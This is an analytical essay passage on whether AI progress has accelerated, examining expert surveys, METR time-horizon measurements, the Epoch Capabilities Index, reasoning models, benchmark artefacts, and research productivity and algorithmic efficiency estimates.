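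The low estimates have held up better in robotics. Robots can fold laundry in demonstrations and move parcels in warehouses, but no robot in ordinary use can match human hands across household jobs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers surveyed again in 2023 still expected it to take 17 years before a machine could install the wiring in a new house.

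Hanson's experts therefore got the order of these fields about right, with language ahead and grasping far behind. Their percentages were much less useful for predicting dates.

### Did later surveys repeat the question?

Grace's team repeated the question about pace in 2022 and 2023. The final version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), includes all three sets of answers.

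| Survey | Faster in second half | Faster in first half | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% | 23% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% | 23% |

They also repeated the question about distance in 2023, and the median extrapolation was 19 years. The direct forecasts were 24 years for machines that outperform people at every task and 93 years for machines that can do every occupation. The extrapolation is close to the first forecast but far from the second, though the two forecasts describe almost the same thing.

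Grace and colleagues take the answers about pace as a sign that AI progress has accelerated over the respondents' careers. This is reasonable if acceleration means a larger amount of progress each year. But a field that improves by a steady 20% a year makes 73% more progress in the second half of a six-year career than in the first, so a researcher who thinks in amounts should answer "faster" even though the percentage rate never changed. The answers are therefore evidence against linear growth, but they don't show whether growth is exponential or faster than exponential.

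Memory could also produce this pattern, as it can in lists of milestones. In 2023 the typical respondent had worked in the area for five years, and so was comparing two very short periods.

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods lists the results only as "coming soon". Other recent surveys asked for forecasts rather than observations of past progress. METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten people with strong forecasting records how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at AI research by 2027.

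### What shifting forecasts can show

Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. That 13-year shift, between surveys little more than a year apart, was too large to be chance and looks like a sign of acceleration.

But forecasts change when people learn something they didn't expect, which need not be a change of pace. Suppose a researcher thinks a field still has 80% of the distance to human level left and covers 1% a year, so getting there will take 80 years. If the researcher then learns that the field has been covering 2% a year all along, the forecast drops to 40 years, although progress hasn't accelerated. Conversely, someone who correctly expects progress to double every decade never has to change the forecast date.

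The dates also depend heavily on wording. In 2023, people asked for the year by which they saw a 50% chance gave a median of 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities at fixed years gave answers that implied 34. Every survey used both wordings, so wording can't explain the shift from 2022 to 2023, but the gap shows how loosely people hold these views. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed people in 2019 who had also answered in 2016, and found that their date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The sample was too small for this 14-year change to be statistically significant.

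Narrower forecasts are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

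The median expert had clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve at this task. But like the failed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s, this error doesn't show whether progress was steady or accelerating.

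## Testing AI systems since 2019 for acceleration

Researchers can give successive AI systems the same tasks, so they no longer have to infer the pace of progress from forecasts and opinions. METR's time-horizon results go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and the research group Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one index. Both show faster progress since about 2024. It is less clear why progress sped up, or whether it also sped up on tasks that a computer can't mark.

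### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years' experience on average and get the same instructions as the AI. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean time of their successful attempts. Each AI system then tries every task six times.

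Next, METR fits a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

odds of success = (h/t)^β

where t is the human time for the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. It works much like the Elo formula for chess, with the task as the opponent. Suppose that h is one hour and β is 1. The system then has even odds on a one-hour task, odds of 4 to 1 (80%) on a 15-minute task, and odds of 1 to 4 (20%) on a four-hour task. Its 50% horizon is an hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the fit uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.

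Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, multiplying by about 3.3 each year. METR also fitted linear and hyperbolic curves to the results up to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better than either. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that the 80% horizons are shorter but follow the same exponential shape.

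A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system works on them. The systems usually finish several times faster than people. If a system has a two-hour horizon, its chance of success averages about 50% across two-hour tasks but varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

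### From seven months to four

In January 2026 METR revised its task set, expanding it from 170 tasks to 228 and increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then measured 14 systems again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these doubling times, with 95% ranges where available:

| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
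| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the original tasks, the range for growth since 2023 includes 196 days, so those results could not rule out an unchanged rate. The range on the revised tasks excludes 196 days, so the evidence for acceleration depends partly on which tasks METR used. With the revision, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the horizon of the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the measured growth steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulty.

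METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on its revised tasks, so the 2019–2025 series combines their old horizons with new ones for later models. If those three systems would also have done about half as well on the revised tasks, the series understates growth between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and makes the later speed-up look larger than it was.

Other estimates based on the original tasks suggest a milder change. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

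Newer systems soon became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours (95% range 5.3 to 66 hours) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March she expected over 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could build tasks to measure it. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

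In November, METR published new results from much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the systems were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the systems to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

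### How exact are the horizons?

The horizons of individual systems are very uncertain. On the revised tasks, the range for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is 170 to 729 minutes. The top is 4.3 times the bottom, or about two doublings, so the measurement can't distinguish systems that are nine months apart, even at the faster rate of growth.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26. An expert who already knows the project would probably take less time than METR reports, because the people it hires start without that background.

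Errors like these affect the growth rate much less than the horizons, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by varying the human times in several ways. A systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

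An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, its recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, so its estimates of recent systems' horizons are too low and growth has been faster than it reports.

The method of analysis also matters more as systems approach the limit of the tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones (METR, 2026). The correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, which is small over seven years but could matter when comparing two successive models.

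WeirdML is a separate test built around unusual machine-learning problems. In early 2026, the horizons calculated from it were doubling about every five months, close to METR's recent rate, but they were almost four times as long as METR's. When METR compared different fields of work, it also found similar growth rates but different horizons for the same system. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

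Hours may be a poor unit for measuring very long tasks. Cotra points out that a team can usefully divide up a month-long project, but not a one-hour debugging job. If AI agents could also divide up long projects, a system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length, and its horizon could rise from weeks to years with little further improvement. Her colleague suggested instead measuring how long a large team would take.

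### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To put tests of different difficulty on one scale, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one formula to all of them:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

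For example, an easy benchmark might have a difficulty of 1 and a hard one a difficulty of 3, both with an α of 2.

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |

This is splicing again, because the middle model does well enough on both benchmarks to link them. The computer makes all these links at once.

Like the Elo rating, this is an interval scale. Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and also used that test to set the scale's unit. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65.

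As in chess, steady gains in points can be exponential growth in something else. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicted METR's time horizons quite well, and they fitted this conversion:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

It gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 annually. At that rate the horizon doubles about every four months, although the paper's main text says five.

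The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses the same method with larger numbers. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two months later it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take about four months. Epoch AI said the new score beat the trend, but one model above the trend is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

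### A change of slope in 2024

The evidence for an earlier change is better. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines to the scores of the best models and used a computer to find the best-fitting date for the join, which was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast.

They also tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it still found one 38% of the time on average. In the real data, the increase fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration. The break of April 2024 would therefore be unconvincing on its own, but METR's tests, which use different tasks, show a similar change at about the same time. A false alarm in one series should not cause a speedup in the other.

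Progress may then have sped up a second time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main result was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If this estimate and the earlier one are both right, the rate roughly quadrupled in two steps.

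Outsiders can't check the second step properly. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the redactions covered most of the evidence it had found most informative. Even with full access, METR's researchers thought much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### An S-curve that flattened too early

METR does not fit an S-curve to its results because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued that a slowdown was already visible. They fitted an S-curve to METR's original results for 15 leading models and found that its turning point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per year, was 6 June 2025. Their curve had an average squared error of 27,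 compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

However, they fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithms. This choice largely determines which models matter. Suppose that a curve is 20% too low for two models on METR's original tasks:

| Model | Horizon | Error in minutes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 5.4 minutes | 1.1 | 1.2 |
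| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | 173 minutes | 35 | 1,200 |

The percentage errors are equal, but the later model counts about a thousand times as much when the fit uses minutes. When it uses logarithms, the two count equally. Fitting minutes therefore mainly tests which curve passes closest to the last few models, and hardly penalises a curve that is wrong by a large factor for the early ones. Deciding whether growth is exponential depends on percentages, so METR's logarithmic scale suits the question better. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that comparing the two errors was unfair, and said they wanted to offer a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

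Later measurements have tested the alternative. The ceiling of this kind of S-curve is twice its height at the turning point. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the height at the June turning point was about 100 minutes and the ceiling was between three and four hours. Before the paper came out, METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 above that ceiling, at 289 minutes, but the range of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling. METR then measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, was well above the ceiling.

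That S-curve was therefore wrong, although one with a later turning point might still be right. Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a system's capability is the product of its basic ability and its skill at step-by-step reasoning. Each follows an S-curve, and their product can look like one long exponential. In their fit, basic ability reached its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its turning point in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

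The results for Opus 4.6 can't refute this version, because they predate the predicted slowdown. The Epoch index is more useful because its November 2026 record was well above the previous best, which would have been unlikely if capability had levelled off that summer. This evidence covers only one autumn, but so far it goes against the forecast.

### Did reasoning models cause the change?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers train it to do this well by rewarding correct solutions. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Every model that raised the best score in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecast made just before reasoning models appeared would have been slightly too low.

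The speed-up could then be a one-time step. Developers at first used little computing power for this kind of training, then increased the amount very quickly. Once it takes up a large share of their computing, they can't keep multiplying it at the same pace. Growth would return to a doubling every seven months, starting from a higher level.

METR's revised results for individual models show how uneven growth was:

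| Interval | Time horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.5 to about 5 minutes | Over two years |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | About 5 to 60 minutes | 80 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 60 to 320 minutes | 113 days |

Each rate depends on only two models, so none is precise. But the horizon barely rose for a year, jumped as reasoning models arrived, and then grew more slowly than during the jump, which is roughly what a one-time step would look like. However, a doubling time of 113 days is still much shorter than the old one of 196, and Opus 4.6 showed no sign of a return to the old pace. If we treat the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as exact, the horizon doubled every 97 days between February 2025 and February 2026, or every 144 days if we use the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6.

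There are other reasons to doubt that reasoning training explains all of the acceleration. The Epoch index began rising faster five months before o1-preview was released, though the data are noisy enough that this date could easily be off by that much. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reasoning training might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but saw no very large jumps. METR's finding at Anthropic, if correct, is also hard to reconcile with a one-time boost, whose effect should have been fading by October 2025.

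A more direct test is to stop a reasoning model from writing out its steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates the model's time horizon under this condition at 15 to 40 minutes. If that is right, the horizon without written reasoning has also been growing faster than before. This would count against the claim that basic ability levelled off in 2024, though not decisively, because the plausible range runs from eight minutes to an hour, and training a model to reason in writing may also improve its immediate answers.

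### Did the tests cause it?

The speed-up could also come from the way METR converts difficulty into time. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore extend a system's horizon across most of that range, and going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

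The fastest growth in the table, from five minutes to an hour, crosses most of this easy stretch. Reasoning models arrived during the same period, so the time horizons alone can't show how much of the growth came from them and how much from the easy stretch. But after February 2025 the horizons were above 30 minutes, where Fithian's relationship is close to METR's assumption, and they still grew much faster than one doubling every seven months. The easy stretch also makes the slow year after GPT-4 more striking, since any real improvement should have lengthened the horizon considerably.

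Scores could also rise faster without a matching improvement in other work if developers concentrate on the skills that tests measure. Models are easier to train on problems that a computer can mark, and computers mark most of METR's tasks.

Results from real work suggest that the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons based on METR's method with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam estimated that the best model in September 2026 had a METR-based horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, Naam found.

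The gap in length is weak evidence about growth, since horizons in two fields can differ by a factor of 100 and still double at the same rate. The slow growth is more relevant, but the data cover only four months at one company. Naam also inferred the METR-based horizons from scores on the Epoch index instead of measuring them. And real requests can be impossible as stated. If a fifth of them were, no system could complete more than 80% of tasks of any length, so even a very capable system would have an 80% horizon close to zero.

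Epoch AI found a similar problem with its own index. In November 2026 it gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard it expects of employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two models have almost the same index score. Models with similar index scores can therefore differ considerably in their usefulness to an employer.

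Ho and colleagues had seen smaller differences of this kind among the benchmarks themselves. Some Claude models did better on a programming test than their index scores predicted and worse on a test involving images, while some Gemini models did the opposite. A single number can't represent both skills, so the index might rise faster only because developers had turned to the skills its benchmarks emphasise. Epoch AI's test of real work can't show whether this happened, because it has results from only one date so far.

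### What would distinguish the explanations

A lasting rise in the growth rate, a one-time step and an artefact of the tests lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Horizons on a fixed set of tasks | Models without written reasoning | Real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting rise | Keep doubling every three to four months, or faster | Also improve faster than before 2024 | Improves faster too |
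| One-time step from reasoning | Return to doubling about every seven months | Improve at the old rate | Jumps once, then improves at the old rate |
| Artefact of the tests | Speed up on some sets of tasks and not others | Depends on the tasks | Shows no change of pace |

More than one of these explanations can be partly true. For tasks that a computer can mark, the evidence up to November 2026 suggests that progress has been faster for at least two years, and that reasoning models and the easy stretch of tasks exaggerated the early part of the speed-up. For work that requires judgement, no record is long enough to show whether progress has sped up.

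Waiting for more time-horizon measurements would be a slow way to decide whether progress is accelerating. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 83 hours a year later if it doubled every 131 days, and 44 hours if it doubled every 196 days. The first forecast is 1.9 times the second, whereas the top of the range for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom. Even if METR could measure new models as precisely as it measured Opus 4.5, the two forecasts would take more than two years to differ by as much as the width of the Opus 4.5 range. Results from many models would shorten the wait, provided they didn't all share the same errors.

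Better measurements could help sooner. METR could time people on the long tasks whose human completion times it has only estimated, and publish enough about those people to show whether the strongest of them did the hardest tasks. Developers could test each new model on the same problems with and without written reasoning. The most valuable addition would be a fixed sample of real work, including tasks that need judgement. People would grade old and new models' work together without knowing which model produced it. This would prevent graders' standards from rising as the models improved, so a change of pace would show up in the quality of the work.

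## Separating faster progress from greater effort

AI capability has risen faster since 2024, but developers have also multiplied their spending on it. A field can advance steadily, or even speed up, while each researcher achieves less, if the number of researchers grows quickly enough. Results alone can't show whether this is happening.

### Research productivity

Economists check for this by dividing growth by effort:

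research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

In this invented example, output grows 35% a year with 100 researchers. Later the field has 18 times as many.

| | Researchers | Output growth (% a year) | Percentage points per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 35 | 0.35 |
| Later, if growth is steady | 1,800 | 35 | 0.019 |
| Later, if growth has doubled | 1,800 | 70 | 0.039 |

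If growth is steady, research productivity has fallen 18-fold. Even if growth has doubled, which makes output look like a success, each researcher contributes only a ninth as much as before.

### Eighteen times the researchers for Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found the steady version of this pattern in computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a logarithmic growth rate of 35% a year. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. They then divided the total by the average pay of highly educated workers, so that rising salaries would not count as rising effort. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired.

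The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, so research productivity fell 18-fold. If productivity had stayed constant, the extra researchers would have raised the growth rate of transistors per chip to about 630% a year, and by 2014 the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling every 40 days.

Chips went through 21 or 22 doublings in those 43 years, so each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the difficulty depends only on how advanced chips already are, each doubling would have taken a fixed number of researchers about 14% longer than the last, so progress would have slowed gradually instead of stopping.

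Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has also fallen in fields other than chips, including by about 5% a year for crop yields. Across the United States economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by almost half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

### Counting effort and ideas

The 18-fold figure depends on which research is counted. Chip companies also work on other things, and the share of Intel's patents related to semiconductors fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each firm's spending that matched its share of semiconductor patents, effort rose 8-fold. A broader count gave a 26-fold rise. Counting Intel alone gave a 347-fold rise, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth.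 The main estimate would also overstate the rise in effort if the early records left out firms that have since disappeared.

Researchers may also duplicate one another's work. If 16 times as many researchers produce only eight times as many ideas, an 18-fold increase in effort counts as about a 9-fold increase, and research productivity fell by a factor of about nine. Duplication makes the decline smaller but doesn't remove it. Help from other fields, such as a new material, can't explain the decline either, because it would make chip researchers look more productive.

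The definition of an idea makes a much larger difference. Bloom and colleagues treat equal percentage improvements as equal numbers of ideas, and they admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. If we instead count the transistors added to a chip each year, that number rose about 3-million-fold from 1971 to 2014. Dividing it by the 18-fold rise in effort gives a 165,000-fold rise in research productivity. The 18-fold fall under their definition therefore doesn't mean that researchers in 2014 accomplished less in every sense.

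### Better algorithms before modern AI

For AI, Genewein and colleagues multiply their yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25. They round this down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", which is the computing that developers would need to get the same results without the better algorithms. Spending is the only factor that is plainly effort, but the other two partly reflect effort too, because growing numbers of researchers produced the better hardware and algorithms.

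*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimates how much algorithms improved before most of the recent boom. It covers programs for logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. Where she could, Grace took the total improvement and subtracted what faster hardware should have contributed. The gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, this means algorithms improve 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold a year, far less than the threefold gain that Genewein and colleagues use.

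Rates of improvement varied widely around the average. Some optimisation programs roughly doubled in speed each year on the same hardware, while the winners of logic-problem competitions improved by 5% to 15% a year. Grace warns that people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast. In logic problems, gains were much larger when someone chose the test problems afterwards than when the organisers chose them in advance. Her overall range is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Research productivity can't be calculated from it either, because hardly anyone recorded how many hours the programmers worked.

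### Recent estimates for AI

Recent studies usually ask how much less computation developers need each year to train a model of the same capability. Ho and colleagues did this with their combined benchmark scale, using the formula

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The average k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each containing models of different sizes trained by the same method. After allowing for growth in computation, b rose by 0.297 units a year in leading models. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold each year.

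A small change in k changes the estimate a lot because k is in an exponent. Using one Llama family gives a fourfold yearly gain, using another gives a twentyfold gain, and the full range is from 1 to 50. Algorithms contributed about 0.3 of the 0.55 capability units that leading models gained each year, or roughly half, which is similar to the share Grace found in chess and Go.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the gain directly. They divided capability into narrow bands, took the first model to reach each band, and looked for later models that matched it with less computation. Depending on the band, the computation needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. Each rate depends on very few models, so chance can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation. Treating this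 as a monthly trend would give a gain of 244 million-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, the first author of the benchmark paper, collects estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. They differ for several reasons besides scarce data:

- **What stays fixed.** Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held constant. This excludes better training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the improvement. Developers can also train a small model to copy a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of its training computation.
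- **Leading or catching up.** MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports 16-fold to 60-fold gains from 2023 to 2025, compared with about threefold in a study of 2012 to 2023. It follows the cheapest models to match a capability that others may have reached first. Those developers could learn from the leaders' published methods or train on the leaders' outputs.
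- **Differences between developers.** One common statistical method assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of one published estimate.

Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The choice of estimate considerably changes the explanation of AI progress, as this table shows. It keeps Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and spending and divides the growth on a logarithmic scale.

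| Yearly gain from algorithms | Total growth a year | Share from hardware | Share from spending | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 6-fold | 23% | 51% | 26% |
| 3-fold | 11-fold | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| 6-fold | 23-fold | 13% | 29% | 58% |
| 10-fold | 38-fold | 11% | 25% | 64% |

### Gains that need large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 to specific inventions. They tested important inventions on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other inventions in the literature contributed less than another tenfold gain, which left more than 99% of the 22,000-fold estimate unexplained.

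Much of the gain in efficiency appears only when models use a lot of computation. Experiments compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ calculations gives a total gain of over 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year.

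Suppose a developer switches to the transformer and keeps its training runs at 10¹⁵ calculations. It gains a factor of 6.3 over the old design. If it later uses 30 times as much computation, that advantage becomes four times as large without any new invention. A study that compares the models will count the whole 26-fold gain as algorithmic progress, although some of it came from spending. Multiplying separate factors for spending and algorithms is therefore only an approximation. If training runs stopped growing, some of what looks like algorithmic progress would stop too.

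The evidence for this is still thin, because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ calculations and the trend was extended to a scale 100,000 times larger. Ho also notes that capability improved in the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training computation. Better data would explain that more easily than larger scale would.

### The slower growth of AI computing

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. This total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success and the arrival of Nvidia's H100 chip caused a surge. Epoch AI saw some signs of further slowing, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

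Quarterly sales add to the total stock of computing, which can grow faster than sales for a while. For example, if the world starts a year with one unit of computing and adds two, its stock triples. If additions then grow 2.5-fold a year, the world adds 5 units in the second year and 12.5 in the third, so the stock grows 2.7-fold and then 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* reports that the total stock has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

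If capability keeps improving at the same rate while growth in computing slows, something else must speed up. Suppose computing grows sixfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective computing grows 18-fold. If growth in computing then drops to 2.5-fold, algorithms must improve 7.2-fold a year to keep effective computing growing 18-fold, which would be a real acceleration in algorithmic progress.

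But the slowdown in chip sales doesn't yet show that this has happened, because leading developers have been taking a growing share of the world's computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was also growing fourfold a year. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, although about half of those models have no estimate and many of the missing ones are recent.

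Newer chips are also especially well suited to some work, such as running AI agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. New chips take time to affect capability because someone has to install them and train models on them, so the surge of 2023 may have contributed to the faster progress that Epoch AI found in April 2026 on three of four measures.

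Effort still increases when its growth slows. If we treat computing as the effort, and computing grows 2.5-fold a year while capability grows at a constant rate, research productivity falls 2.5-fold a year. If computing grew sixfold a year, productivity would fall sixfold.

### Chollet's argument and the feedback reply

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that exponentially growing effort produces only linear scientific progress. The number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, yet he judges that physics may have advanced slightly less from 1940 to 1990 than from 1890 to 1940. In his view, the first people in a field make the important, easy discoveries, and each later advance takes several times as much effort, so the growth in difficulty cancels out the growth in effort.

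Chollet illustrated this with a simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random cost. Researchers arrived one at a time with 100 points of effort to spend and chose the best combination still available. On average, the first earned 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline, but the first drop is 61% and the second is 21%. A second drop of 61% would have left the third researcher with only about 120. The simulation also guarantees that discoveries will run out because it fixes their number at the start. Chollet answered that new fields open up linearly too, but he had no data on this and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

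Chollet's conclusion is closer to that of Bloom and colleagues than it seems. When the number of transistors doubles every two years, its growth is exponential, but the count of doublings rises linearly. In both accounts, exponentially rising effort brings equal steps of progress. A doubling of transistors can be measured, whereas the step in Chollet's account is a unit of scientific importance that nobody has defined.

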